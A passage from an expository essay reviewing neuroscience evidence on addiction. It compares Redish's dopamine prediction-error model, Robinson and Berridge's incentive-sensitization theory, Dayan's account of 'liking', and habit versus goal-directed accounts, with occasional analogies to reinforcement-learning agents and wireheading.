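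Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this prediction with cocaine in 2007 and found ordinary blocking. That is a serious problem for the model, because Redish based it on assumptions about cocaine and named cocaine in the prediction.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, suggested that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine raises dopamine levels but makes dopamine neurons fire less, whereas nicotine increases their brief bursts of firing. If those bursts carry the prediction error, nicotine should be more likely than cocaine to escape blocking. The argument is reasonable, but if it is right, the model no longer applies to cocaine, the drug it was designed to explain.

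The experiment used 134 male rats. For ten days, some rats got food or nicotine together with a first cue, a light or a tone, while the others got the cue and the reward at separate times. For the next four days, a second cue accompanied the reward. The researchers then gave the rats two levers, one of which briefly turned on a cue and delivered nothing else. If a rat had learned to value the cue, it should make more than half of its presses on that lever.

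For food, 69% of presses turned on the second cue in rats that had no earlier predictor, compared with 59% in rats that had one, which is ordinary blocking. For nicotine, the shares were 55% and 57%. Neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue reliably more than chance, so there was little learning for the first cue to block. The researchers took the lack of a difference between these groups as evidence that nicotine escapes blocking, but the direct test of whether blocking differed between food and nicotine was not significant (p = 0.08).

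The researchers then analyzed the quarter of rats that had responded most to the first cue, seven from the nicotine group and eight from the food group. From the first cue to the second, the food rats' share fell from 92% to 66%, and the nicotine rats' share fell from 91% to 74%. Only the food rats' drop was statistically significant. However, with seven animals, a 17-point drop can easily fail to reach significance, and the analysis had no comparison group of similarly responsive nicotine rats without an earlier predictor.

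Redish's 2021 chapter says that most nicotine rats showed normal blocking and the high responders showed none, exactly as his model predicted. The claim about most rats is wrong, because the full nicotine group showed no clear learning about the second cue in either condition. The high responders may have shown no blocking, but the evidence for this comes from seven rats.

### Smaller doses, shocks and weak light

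If every dose adds at least D, an animal should value the drug more and more, even when the doses get smaller. In 2010 Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then took one lever away and reduced the dose on the other. Redish's model predicts that the remaining lever would gain value, but he concedes in the chapter that the results did not fit. The rats seem to have registered that the dose was worse than expected, which a minimum of D would make impossible.

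Because of the floor, a punishment that coincides with the drug has no effect in the model. If a shock worth −100 arrives together with the drug, the first expression inside the braces becomes very negative, so the formula returns the second, and the drug's value still goes up. Penalties that the animal incurs on the way to the drug do count, which is why the simulated users responded to price. In the Geneva experiments, though, most of the mice stopped taking cocaine when it came with shocks, so the model could at best describe the minority that continued.

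The same laboratory's experiments with light are even closer to the situation in the model, because the light activates dopamine neurons directly. Mice that received the short stimulation at least 500 more times came no closer to preferring it to fat. Repeated errors of a fixed size should have kept raising the stimulation's value. Perhaps the brain had already compensated and limited this growth, as Redish allowed, but then the floor no longer explains why some animals come to value a drug above everything else.

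Redish replies that drug use and addiction are different. Most animals that take drugs still take less when getting them becomes harder or more unpleasant, and they may be trying to keep the drug in their blood at a steady level. On this view, the drug's learned value grows without limit only in a subset of animals, and experiments that average over all of them miss it. The shock experiments do show such a subset, but the 2004 formula doesn't determine which animals belong to it. Under that formula, the value should eventually grow without limit in every user with a positive D, so Redish's argument requires some further difference between individuals.

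### What dopamine neurons do when they see a drug cue

The behavioural tests are indirect. If the learned value of a drug cue grows without limit, dopamine neurons should respond much more strongly to it than to a cue for an ordinary reward. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by recording from individual neurons while rats heard three tones, one predicting sugar water, one predicting an infusion of the fast-acting opioid remifentanil, and one predicting nothing.

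The 21 dopamine neurons in the comparison responded about equally to the drug tone and the sugar tone. Indifference to the drug doesn't explain this, because the rats worked longer for remifentanil than for sugar when each further reward required more effort than the last.

In a second experiment, one tone meant water and another meant water plus remifentanil. The researchers recorded neurons on drug-free days to avoid the drug's direct effects on them. Most of the drug-experienced rats went to the drug port more eagerly during its tone. Their neurons responded slightly more to that tone than to the water tone, but so did the neurons of rats that had only received salt solution with the water. The difference between the groups was larger. Neurons in drug-experienced rats fired more at rest and responded more to both tones, the lever and the water.

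Lehmann and colleagues propose that opioids increase the dopamine system's response to rewards and cues in general, at least in the surroundings where the animal takes the drug. One rat in the second experiment had taken plenty of remifentanil without becoming keener on its cue, and its neurons looked like those of the rats with no drug experience. One rat is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that the general increase is related to craving. A general increase doesn't explain why the other rats were keener on the drug in particular.

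This is the most direct evidence against the model, but it comes from an opioid, and the case for dopamine is weaker for opioids than for cocaine. Remifentanil also raised the neurons' firing gradually, over tens of seconds, whereas Redish's D is a brief surge on arrival. A slow rise may not train a cue in the same way. Someone could still defend the model for nicotine or amphetamine, but not as a general account of addictive drugs.

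### Repairs to the model

When D is 0, the floor in Redish's formula is also 0, so no error can be negative, and food that stopped coming would keep its value forever. This is a slip, because Redish writes that the formula reduces to ordinary learning in that case. Kalhan and colleagues, who include Redish, apply the floor only when there is a drug.

They also make some errors count more than others. The weight on an error depends on the error itself and on the average error the agent has experienced in that situation. Leaving out the part of their formula that deals with delay, it is:

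weight = 1 + log[(error + average error)² + 1]

If the average error is 1 and we use natural logarithms, a good surprise of size 1 gets a weight of about 2.6, while a bad one of the same size gets a weight of 1. The agent learns less from bad experiences than from good ones, so its values can drift upwards. In simulations, the model reproduces some features of craving and of addictions that don't involve drugs, but the formula for the weight is the researchers' own proposal.

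The 2004 model has trouble explaining addictions without drugs, such as gambling. *Disordered gambling*, a review of research on gambling as an addiction, criticizes the model for implying that drugs have a special power to create addiction. Unpredictable rewards also keep producing prediction errors, and Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, suggest that drugs mimic this effect. In the ordinary formula, though, the positive errors from wins and the negative errors from losses eventually average out to zero. A model has to treat wins and losses differently to get runaway values from gambling. A 2007 model by Redish and colleagues did this by letting wins raise the value of a situation, while losses led the agent to decide that it had been in a different kind of situation.

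In *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021), Shimomura, Kato and Morita instead attribute addiction to how the brain represents which situations lead to which. They argue that this representation can become rigid after a long-standing habit, such as drinking, smoking or gambling, which makes the habit especially hard to resist. Redish also came to treat his original mechanism as one possibility among several. With Jensen and Johnson, he proposed a broader account in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008), which is more plausible than a single formula but harder to refute. In this account, addiction can result from various weaknesses in the brain's decision-making, including an excess dopamine signal, a false belief about what smoking does for you, or a tendency to ignore the future.

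*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) proposes a hierarchical model that deals with blocking better than the other revisions do. Its agent has several levels of control, from abstract choices, such as whether to seek the drug, down to particular movements. Each level learns partly from the value that the level above assigns, and the drug adds a bias to the error at each step down, so the lower levels overvalue the drug more than the abstract level does. If punishment comes early, while the abstract level still controls behaviour, the agent stops before the lower levels have learned much. After long use, the lower levels can sustain the behaviour despite punishment. *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this model and adds a bias of +D to the error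 for drug rewards.

If a drug adds a bias of D with no floor, the prediction error eventually reaches zero as expectation rises. Blocking can then occur, and a smaller dose than expected can produce a negative error. But the drug's value ends up at R + D, the same as for a larger reward, as the last column of the table shows. If the agent had only one level, we could not tell from its choices whether the drug had corrupted its updates or counted as more reward. The answer would depend on whether the brain's own reward term includes D, which nobody knows.

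With several levels, the two faults again have different effects. A larger reward would raise the drug's value at every level, whereas an accumulating bias makes its value differ between levels. An addict with this bias could correctly judge that the drug isn't worth it and still keep taking it.

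## Do addicted people want the drug, the pleasure or the signal?

Redish's model does not include pleasure, and its agent chooses by learned value. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, include pleasure in their theory of addiction mainly to separate it from dopamine.

They published the theory in 1993 because the usual explanation of addiction left a lot unexplained. It says that people start taking a drug because it feels good and continue because stopping feels terrible. But people get addicted to nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. Many also relapse months or years after quitting, when withdrawal is long over.

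### Incentive sensitization in three steps

The theory starts from sensitization, a change that drugs cause in the brain. Researchers in the 1980s noticed that some effects of amphetamine and cocaine grow with repeated use, the opposite of tolerance. Later doses made rats more active than the first dose had, and released more dopamine in their brains. Sensitization varies a lot between individuals, depending on factors such as genes, sex and past stress. Binges with gaps between them produce more sensitization than continuous use.

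Second, sensitization lasts. Robinson and Berridge cite evidence that it persists for months to years in rats and people, although tolerance can hide it for the first few weeks after heavy use.

The third step is that dopamine produces "wanting" and not "liking". "Wanting" here is narrower than the everyday word. Someone who wants a holiday usually has some idea of what it will be like and why it would be good. Robinson and Berridge use "wanting", or incentive salience, to mean a pull that often comes from a cue and can go against what the person believes and intends.

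Together, the steps imply that a vulnerable person who keeps taking a drug will feel an increasingly strong pull when they encounter its cues, even if they enjoy the drug no more than before. The pull comes in bursts and depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes during a long flight, when they can't smoke, but start to as landing approaches.

In Redish's model, addicts overvalue the drug because errors have accumulated in the value they learned for it. In a sensitized addict, an overreactive dopamine system would turn the drug's value into too strong a pull even if the addict had learned that value correctly. The 2009 model that multiplies a drug's reward by a factor is a mathematical version of this idea.

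### Rats that liked sugar but would not eat

Babies, apes and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge used these expressions to measure "liking" in rats. Drugs that block dopamine did not change the rats' reactions to sugar. He had expected the drugs to weaken those reactions because, like most neuroscientists at the time, he thought dopamine caused pleasure.

A more drastic experiment used a toxin that destroys dopamine fibres. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in their nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum never ate, drank or pursued any other reward voluntarily. But they still showed normal "liking" when researchers put sugar solution into their mouths. They could even learn to dislike the taste after it was paired with something unpleasant.

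Losing that much dopamine also impairs movement, so the rats' failure to eat doesn't prove that they had stopped "wanting" food. The opposite experiment helps somewhat. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food, but their faces showed no more enjoyment of it.

Studies of people have found similar results. Suppressing dopamine lowers how much people say they want a reward, including a drug, but not how much they say they like it. Parkinson's patients, whose brains have lost much of their dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are too apathetic to seek them out.

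Turner doubted that pleasure and reward prediction error were the same thing, and these experiments largely support him for sweet tastes. Dopamine may still play a part in the high from an injected drug, which a rat's reaction to sugar on its tongue doesn't measure.

### Working for a dose that feels like nothing

Addicted people may seek a drug even at a dose too small to feel, which suggests that they don't take it only for pleasure. In an experiment described by the drug researcher Marian Fischman, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button gave salt solution and the other gave a dose of cocaine so low that it had no detectable effect on the heart and circulation and the users felt nothing. They pressed the cocaine button more, even though they said that both buttons were giving them placebo and often insisted that they had tried both equally.

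Opioid users in a similar study worked for a very low dose of morphine but not for placebo, even though they, too, mistook the morphine for placebo.

These people were not after a high they could notice. They didn't know they were choosing a drug, so they can't have been deliberately seeking dopamine either. They resemble the trash robot, in which reward strengthened an action without becoming one of the robot's goals.

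Robinson and Berridge interpret the results as "wanting" without pleasure or conscious desire, but the experiments don't establish this. A learned tendency to press one button would produce the same choices without any motivational pull. The low doses might also have produced a little "liking" that the users didn't notice and so didn't report. Robinson and Berridge themselves cite an experiment in which faces flashed too briefly to see changed how much people wanted a drink, although the people noticed no change in their feelings.

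### Parkinson's patients who start to gamble

Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with L-Dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly. Patients who take neither are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or to develop addictions to activities such as gambling. Up to 45% of patients on medication may experience strong new urges, and some begin compulsively gambling, shopping, binge eating, or pursuing sex or pornography.

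A tablet works for hours whatever the patient is doing, so patients don't gamble to get its effect. Robinson and Berridge think the medication sensitizes the dopamine system of vulnerable patients, which strengthens the pull of gambling and its cues. A learning theorist could reply that extra dopamine activity hides the negative prediction error after a loss, so the patient comes to overvalue gambling. On either explanation, a drug that acts on the reward system makes patients pursue something other than the drug.

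Other patients do pursue the medication. They take much more L-Dopa than their doctors prescribe, and some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. Their craving can continue or grow just after a dose, so it isn't simply a wish to escape withdrawal. They don't like L-Dopa more than other patients do. In a brain-imaging study, the amount of dopamine it released in these patients correlated with how compulsively they wanted it, but not with how much they liked it.

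This is about the closest medical example of a craving for dopamine. But the patients collect tablets, and we can't tell from their behaviour whether they care about anything the tablets do in the brain.

### The lever and the food tray

In the theory, much of the pull comes from cues, and an experiment with rats shows how attractive a cue can become. A lever slides into the cage, and shortly afterwards food drops into a tray somewhere else, whatever the rat does. Some rats go to the tray when the lever appears, which researchers call goal-tracking. Others show sign-tracking, which means they go to the lever and often nibble or bite it, although this gets them nothing.

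According to *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, drugs that block dopamine stop rats from learning or performing sign-tracking but not goal-tracking. In sign-trackers, but not in goal-trackers, the dopamine burst in the nucleus accumbens moves from the food to the lever, as it moved from the juice to the light in Schultz's monkeys. This difference is hard to explain if the burst is purely a prediction error, because goal-trackers have also learned that the lever predicts food. It fits the view that the burst makes a cue attractive.

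The separation is only partial. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* found that rats needed D1 dopamine receptors to learn either sign-tracking or goal-tracking, but needed D2 receptors only for sign-tracking.

Sign-trackers seem indifferent to the food's value. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that making the food less valuable reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking. Other groups have found the same, although *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that Derman and colleagues dispute this finding.

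Some drug users "chase ghosts", which means hunting for pebbles that look like lumps of the drug. Drug cues also capture users' attention. In one study of heroin users, those whose attention was most drawn to heroin cues were more likely to relapse within the next three months.

### How to make a rat pursue an electric shock

Berridge and others have used optogenetics to create strong attractions in rats. They use light to stimulate neurons in the central amygdala, a small region that receives dopamine fibres and helps give events motivational significance, only when the rat gets or approaches one particular thing.

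In *Optogenetic Activation of the Central Amygdala Generates Addiction-like Preference for Reward*, Tom, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) gave rats two levers that both delivered sugar. One also triggered the light, and the rats came to press it almost exclusively. *Corticotropin releasing factor (CRF) systems* reports a similar experiment with two equal cocaine options. Here the light stimulated only neurons containing CRF, a messenger usually associated with stress, in either the amygdala or the nucleus accumbens. The rats came to prefer the cocaine paired with light by about four to one, and were willing to work twice as hard for it.

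Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, offered rats a choice between sugar and cocaine, with one of the two paired with light. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to light, chose the two about equally. Rats whose neurons did respond pursued whichever reward came with the light, sugar or cocaine, and ignored the other. By the fourth day, they were choosing the paired reward 87% of the time.

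Other rats could touch a metal rod that gave a mild electric shock. The light came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed away, and most of them kicked bedding towards it, which is how rats defend themselves against a threat. Stimulated rats touched the rod five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock and soon came back. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, the rats climbed over it.

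The shocks apparently still hurt, and the rats didn't seem to want the shocks themselves. They sniffed at the rod and sometimes held a paw back for a moment before touching it. Warlow and colleagues conclude that "wanting" can occur without any "liking".

### Would the rats work for the light alone?

A simpler possible explanation is that the stimulation is rewarding and the rats treat the rod as a button that turns it on. They would then be pursuing a signal in their own brains and putting up with shocks to get it, which is much closer to wireheading.

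To check this, Warlow and colleagues let 29 of the stimulated rats turn on the light by touching an empty metal spout, with no shock, sugar or cocaine. Only seven worked robustly for the light. Those seven were no more attracted to the rod, or to the sugar or cocaine that came with light, than the rats that ignored the spout. However, the strongest self-stimulators chewed the rod more.

In a larger experiment, described in *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) stimulated either amygdala neurons of all types or only those with D1 dopamine receptors. Both groups of rats took about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than two for control rats. The result was less clear because this time about 60% of the rats also worked for the light alone, some of them hundreds of times a session.

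The eleven rats that never worked for the light are therefore the important ones. Over the first three days they took about 14 shocks a day, compared with about 17 for the others, a small difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers turned the light back on after a day without it, the gap was wider, roughly 9 shocks against 16. The difference was still not statistically significant, but with so few animals a real one would have been hard to detect.

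Nguyen and Berridge add that a rat could have had the light without any shocks by staying near the rod and not touching it, and that no rat did this. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most of the light the rats got came without shocks. They spent between a third and nearly half of each session close enough to get the light, and touched the rod only occasionally.

Their test with a dummy rod is more convincing. The dummy looked much like the real rod but gave no shock, and touching it turned on the light only on some days. If the rats had wanted the light, they should have touched the dummy more on those days, but they touched it 18 to 20 times a session either way.

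Another result from the 2020 experiments counts against the idea that the light is simply a reward. When a tone warned of a shock that rats couldn't avoid, stimulation made them freeze for longer at the tone. A reward should have made the tone less frightening or had no effect. Warlow and colleagues suggest that stimulation amplifies the significance of events that already matter to the animal, such as sugar, cocaine or a shock, which would leave little to amplify at an empty spout.

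Fraser, Kim and colleagues (2024) at Johns Hopkins University found something different in *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus*. They gave rats two bottles, and licking one of them triggered stimulation of the central amygdala. The rats drank more from that bottle when both held the same liquid, but stimulation did not reliably make them drink more alcohol when the other bottle held sugar. The rats also drank more plain water when it came with stimulation, and Fraser and colleagues describe the stimulation as reinforcing.

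*Optogenetic Central Amygdala Stimulation is Highly Reinforcing and Strongly Outcompetes Fentanyl Self-Administration* (Chaloux-Pinette, Mirelez-Prince and colleagues, 2024) reports that male rats chose stimulation of the central amygdala over fentanyl, a powerful opioid, even when the stimulation took more effort or came after a delay. Female rats worked eagerly for the stimulation but didn't prefer it to fentanyl when they could take both freely. When choosing one ruled out the other, both sexes preferred the stimulation.

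The laboratories may have stimulated somewhat different mixtures of neurons. Nguyen and Berridge found that rats tended to avoid stimulation of amygdala neurons with D2 receptors, so whether a rat likes the stimulation for its own sake could depend on which neurons the light reaches. If rats work for the light alone, we can't tell how far the rod or the cocaine is the real target. But the signal is a poor candidate, and the rod a better one, for rats that ignore the light alone and still return to the rod. The light in these experiments acts on the amygdala and reaches the dopamine system only indirectly. Animals do work for direct stimulation of dopamine neurons, as the Geneva mice did.

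### Do addicts need to crave, or to stop enjoying the drug?

The 1993 paper had "drug craving" in its title, and critics have pointed out that people sometimes relapse without feeling craving. Robinson and Berridge reply that craving usually matters. In a meta-analysis, each one-point rise in measures of craving and responses to cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. They say that "wanting" may be unconscious when people feel no craving.

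The second part of the reply makes the theory harder to test, because craving supports it and the absence of craving doesn't count against it. To avoid this, researchers have to measure "wanting" without relying on reported craving or drug use, for example by measuring attention to drug cues or the brain's response to them.

Another criticism is that many addicted people still enjoy their drug. Robinson and Berridge accept this. They blame a figure in their 1993 paper, which showed "liking" in decline, for the impression that their theory requires liking to fall. The theory requires only that the gap between wanting and liking widen. In a ten-year study of drinkers, it did widen among people who developed alcohol use disorder, whose wanting increased while their liking stayed high and stable. Stable liking can't explain why the wanting grew. But these drinkers did enjoy alcohol, so enjoyment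 could still have been part of what they were after.

### Does the theory fit opioids?

The incentive-sensitization theory of addiction is built on dopamine, so the dispute over whether heroin works through dopamine is a particular problem for it. Robinson and Berridge (2026) discuss the critics' strongest evidence in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*. In one study, brain scans of people addicted to heroin detected no rise in dopamine after a 50 mg injection, although it made them high. A second study found no rise when people addicted to heroin expected the drug.

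Robinson and Berridge answer that the people in these studies had used heroin for about a decade, were taking methadone, and were scanned only 24 hours after the last dose, when tolerance might hide sensitization. The scans are also insensitive. Earlier work suggests that dopamine must rise about fivefold to change the scan signal by 10%, so the 8–9% change that morphine caused in former opioid users who were not dependent probably reflects a large rise in dopamine.

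This is a fair reason not to read much into scans that found nothing. The theory still lacks the evidence it most needs, which is that heroin cues release dopamine in addicted people. Many other scans show that opioid cues activate regions such as the nucleus accumbens, and in one study activity there rose with craving. But those scans track blood oxygen, which is at best an indirect sign of dopamine.

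Animal experiments also support the theory. In *Distinct µ-opioid ensembles trigger positive and negative fentanyl reinforcement*, mice pressed a lever to silence the neurons that inhibit their dopamine neurons. The more fentanyl the researchers injected beforehand, the less the mice pressed, as expected if the drug was already silencing those inhibitory neurons. Lehmann and colleagues recorded a general increase in dopamine responses after opioids. This fits the theory only partly, because in the theory an addict's "wanting" becomes focused on the drug.

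If people can get high on heroin with no detectable rise in dopamine, as the scans suggest, that is evidence against a dopamine theory of heroin addiction, but it is also what one would expect if dopamine doesn't cause pleasure.

### Pleasure as a first guess

Robinson and Berridge show that "liking" and "wanting" can occur separately, but they don't explain why a brain would have both. Peter Dayan, one of the researchers who first matched dopamine recordings to the prediction error, suggests a reason in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022). An animal eats to be nourished, but its gut takes a long time to detect whether a meal was nourishing. By then it is hard to tell which action led to the nourishment. A pleasant taste lets the animal guess immediately that the food is nourishing.

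In Dayan's model, the guess, φ, enters the prediction error only as a change from one moment to the next:

δ = r + [φ(new) − φ(old)] + V(new) − V(old)

When an animal first tastes a flavour that is very sweet but has no food value, φ rises from 0 to 2, so the error is +2, and the animal starts to value whatever led to the flavour. Later, no nourishment reaches the gut, so φ drops back to 0, r is 0, and the error is −2. Over repeated meals, this second error moves back to the moment of tasting and cancels the first. In Dayan's simulation, the sweet, empty flavour gained value quickly and then lost all of it, while a nourishing flavour with no sweetness gained value slowly and kept it.

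Dayan accepts that dopamine doesn't cause the facial expressions of "liking", but he disagrees with Robinson and Berridge about what it means when "liking" and "wanting" diverge. In their theory of addiction, the divergence is a malfunction. In his model, the two are earlier and later estimates of the same thing, so they should diverge whenever the earlier estimate was wrong, and the later one should take precedence.

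Dayan writes mostly about food. If his model extends to drugs, a drug that imitates the later signal of real worth would keep its value no matter how it felt, and the addict would have a false estimate of its worth. This view is closer to Redish's than to Robinson and Berridge's. The shock rod results are hard to explain this way. When Nguyen and Berridge turned off the light, the rats' contacts with the rod fell to less than a quarter within a single session, and contacts recovered the next day when the light came back. An estimate of long-run worth should not change that fast, unless the rats were seeking the light all along.

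### What the wanting is attached to

If incentive-sensitization theory is right, an addicted person's dopamine system overreacts to a pipe, a street corner or the thought of the drug, which makes the drug and its cues hard to resist. The person can pursue the drug without aiming at pleasure or knowing what dopamine is. Dopamine causes the pursuit but isn't its goal, much as hunger hormones make people look for food and not for a change in their hormones.

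That supports Turner's prediction that trained agents won't primarily value their reward signal. But addicts may still sometimes seek reward for its own sake. People know that drugs feel good and can take them for that reason, like the person in Turner's example who eats pizza for the reward.

The theory fits less well with Turner's account of how reward works. In the trash robot, reward affects the next choice only by changing the weights. If Robinson and Berridge are right, dopamine also acts at the moment of choice, by strengthening the wanting triggered by whatever cue is present. A sensitized person can therefore want a drug more strongly than what they have learned about it would justify, and more on a stressful day than on a calm one. The simple learning algorithms Turner had in mind have no such mechanism, so to that extent addiction is evidence about brains rather than about reinforcement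 learning in general.

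## Is compulsive drug use a habit or a plan?

A trash robot that presses its button by reflex can look just like one whose goal is to have the button pressed. Similarly, someone who pours a drink every evening may do it for the effect, or the sight of the bottle may simply trigger the pouring. Psychologists have a test that can distinguish these cases, and for about twenty years they have argued over how addicted people and animals perform on it.

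### How to tell a habit from a plan

A goal-directed action depends on what the person or animal expects it to bring and how much they value that now. A habit is an action that a stimulus triggers directly, whatever the outcome is currently worth. The test is called outcome devaluation, and with rats it goes like this:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it pellets and then a drug that makes it sick.
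3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

If the rat presses less than rats whose pellets kept their value, its pressing was goal-directed, and if it presses just as much, the pressing was a habit. The lever must deliver no pellets during the test because habits also change with experience. Even a rat acting purely from habit would slow down if each press still brought a pellet it now disliked.

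The trash robot has only habits in this sense. If cleared trash became worthless overnight, the robot would keep clearing it until new rewards changed its weights.

In cocaine studies, researchers often train rats to press a "seeking" lever for access to a "taking" lever, which delivers the drug. They then let the rat press the taking lever without getting the drug until it stops, and test whether it still presses the seeking lever. Human participants usually learn two responses that earn different rewards. Researchers then devalue one reward and have participants choose between the responses without seeing what they earn.

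The two-stage task doesn't devalue anything. *Bad habits–good goals?* (Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with rockets and planets. Rocket A flies to the yellow planet 70% of the time and to the red planet 30% of the time, and rocket B does the reverse. On each planet, the player picks one of two aliens, which may give a reward. Each alien's chance of giving one drifts slowly.

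The informative trials are the ones with an unusual flight. Suppose you take rocket A, it lands on the red planet, and an alien there rewards you. Under a model-free strategy, you repeat the rewarded choice and take rocket A again, which gives you only a 30% chance of getting back to that alien. Under a model-based strategy, you use your knowledge of the routes and switch to rocket B, which gives you a 70% chance. Many researchers treat the model-free strategy as habitual and the model-based one as goal-directed.

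### From action to habit to compulsion

In 2005 Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins, neuroscientists at the University of Cambridge, proposed that addiction develops in stages. People first seek a drug for its effects. With repetition, the seeking becomes a habit that drug cues trigger. In a minority of users, the habit becomes a compulsion that persists despite serious harm.

*The transition to compulsion in addiction* (Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt, 2020) matches these stages to parts of the striatum. Early on, the nucleus accumbens, in the lower (ventral) striatum, helps make the drug reinforcing, and the inner part of the upper (dorsal) striatum supports goal-directed seeking. After weeks of practice, control passes to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, which rats also need for food-seeking habits.

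This could happen through a series of loops between the striatum and the midbrain. Neurons in the accumbens project back to the midbrain, where they release neighbouring dopamine neurons from inhibition. Those dopamine neurons project to a region slightly further along the striatum, which also projects back to the midbrain. After several such loops, the signal reaches the dorsal striatum. Keramati and Gutkin based their hierarchical model of addiction on this spiral of connections.

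In one experiment with the two-lever chain, rats' cocaine seeking became insensitive to devaluation. Inactivating the outer dorsal striatum made it sensitive again, so the rats had kept the ability to act on a plan. Alcohol seeking made a similar shift over four to seven weeks. In human brain scans, drug cues activate the ventral striatum in recreational drinkers and cannabis users, but the dorsal striatum in people with addictions.

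A habit alone isn't an addiction. Someone who drives to work by habit can still take another road when the usual one is closed. Everitt and Robbins therefore propose that addiction also involves a loss of control by the prefrontal cortex, which normally restrains habits.

To study this, researchers changed the two-lever chain so that seeking led to the taking lever on half the trials and to a mild shock on the other half. According to *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, all rats with a short history of cocaine use stopped seeking, but about one in five of those with a long history continued. In the rats that continued, neurons in one part of the prefrontal cortex were unusually inactive. Activating that area with light reduced their seeking, and silencing it in the other rats made them seek more despite the shocks. Lüscher and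 his co-authors note that the light might have changed how much the shocks hurt.

If this account is right, compulsive users are like the robot with the reflex. Past rewards shaped their behaviour without making them value the dopamine signal, which is what Turner would predict.

The account fits less well with the mice in Lüscher's laboratory in Geneva that stimulated their own dopamine neurons. The pathway that was stronger in the persistent mice starts in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps track what rewards are worth. When the researchers strengthened the pathway in mice that had given up, the mice began to persist. Weakening it in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

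Lüscher and colleagues suggest that the persistent mice overvalue the stimulation, which would make their behaviour goal-directed. They base this on what the orbitofrontal cortex usually does, so a devaluation test would be better evidence. Still, habit theory may be least accurate for the animals that come closest to wireheading. The review doesn't resolve the conflict. Overvaluing may come early in addiction and loss of control later, or drugs may affect the brain more widely than stimulation with light does.

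### Cocaine users who kept pressing

The best-known human evidence for habit theory comes from a 2016 experiment by Karen Ersche and colleagues, which Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* reprints with annotations. They tested 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 with no history of chronic drug or alcohol abuse.

Participants saw a picture of an animal and learned by trial and error which response earned points and a picture of another animal. After long training, participants learned from the researchers that some of these outcome pictures no longer earned points. They were supposed to respond only when doing so would lead to a picture that still earned points. Cocaine users responded more often than the other participants for pictures that no longer earned points, but equally often for pictures that still did.

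In a second task, participants learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to one wrist or the other. The researchers then visibly disconnected one wrist from the shock equipment. Cocaine users were no more likely than the other participants to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist, so their persistence in the first task did not extend to avoiding harm.

Cocaine addiction explained about 13% of the variation in how strongly people showed the habit in the picture task. Poor learning during training and stressful life events were stronger predictors, and a model that included them explained 31%. Because the task used points and pictures of animals rather than cocaine, it shows at most that cocaine users fall into habits easily. It doesn't show whether they use cocaine out of habit.

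### The case for a plan

Lee Hogarth, a psychologist at the University of Exeter, thinks that addicted people mostly take drugs for the effects they expect, especially when they feel bad. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) collects 11 devaluation tests in human drug users. In eight, users were no more habitual than other people, or heavier users were no more habitual than lighter ones.

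The other three tests, including Ersche's picture task, favoured habit theory. But in all three, the users who seemed habitual also knew less about how the task worked, for example which response led to which outcome. In the eight negative tests, users had no such gap in knowledge. Participants who don't know which response leads to a worthless picture can't choose to avoid it, so they will seem to be acting from habit. Hogarth suspects that the users who seemed habitual had not engaged with the task.

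Ersche and colleagues suggest instead that cocaine users may rely on habits because they learn poorly about outcomes. Hogarth replies that the users were also worse at knowing which response went with which stimulus, which a habit learner should have picked up. This makes disengagement a more likely explanation, although three tests are limited evidence.

Results from the two-stage task are similar. Four of nine tests found weaker planning or stronger habits in drug users or in heavier users, but in one of the four, the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for cognitive speed. None of the nine checked whether participants had understood the task.

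Tests with an actual drug are more relevant. In one set of experiments, young adult smokers made choices that earned them tobacco or chocolate. The researchers then lowered the value of tobacco by letting participants smoke until they had had enough, by showing them health warnings, or by giving them a nicotine nasal spray. Each method made participants choose tobacco less often right away, before they could learn from new rewards, as goal-directed smokers should.

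Low mood had the opposite effect. In another experiment, smokers who had just smoked their fill went through a procedure to put them in a good or bad mood. The good-mood group chose tobacco less, as expected, but those whose mood got worse chose it more than before. In a similar experiment, reading depressing statements made people who had said they drank to cope choose alcohol more often.

The effect of mood is weaker evidence for a plan than the effect of satiety. A bad mood could itself be the stimulus that triggers habitual smoking, so a rise in smoking doesn't show that the smoker expects anything from it.

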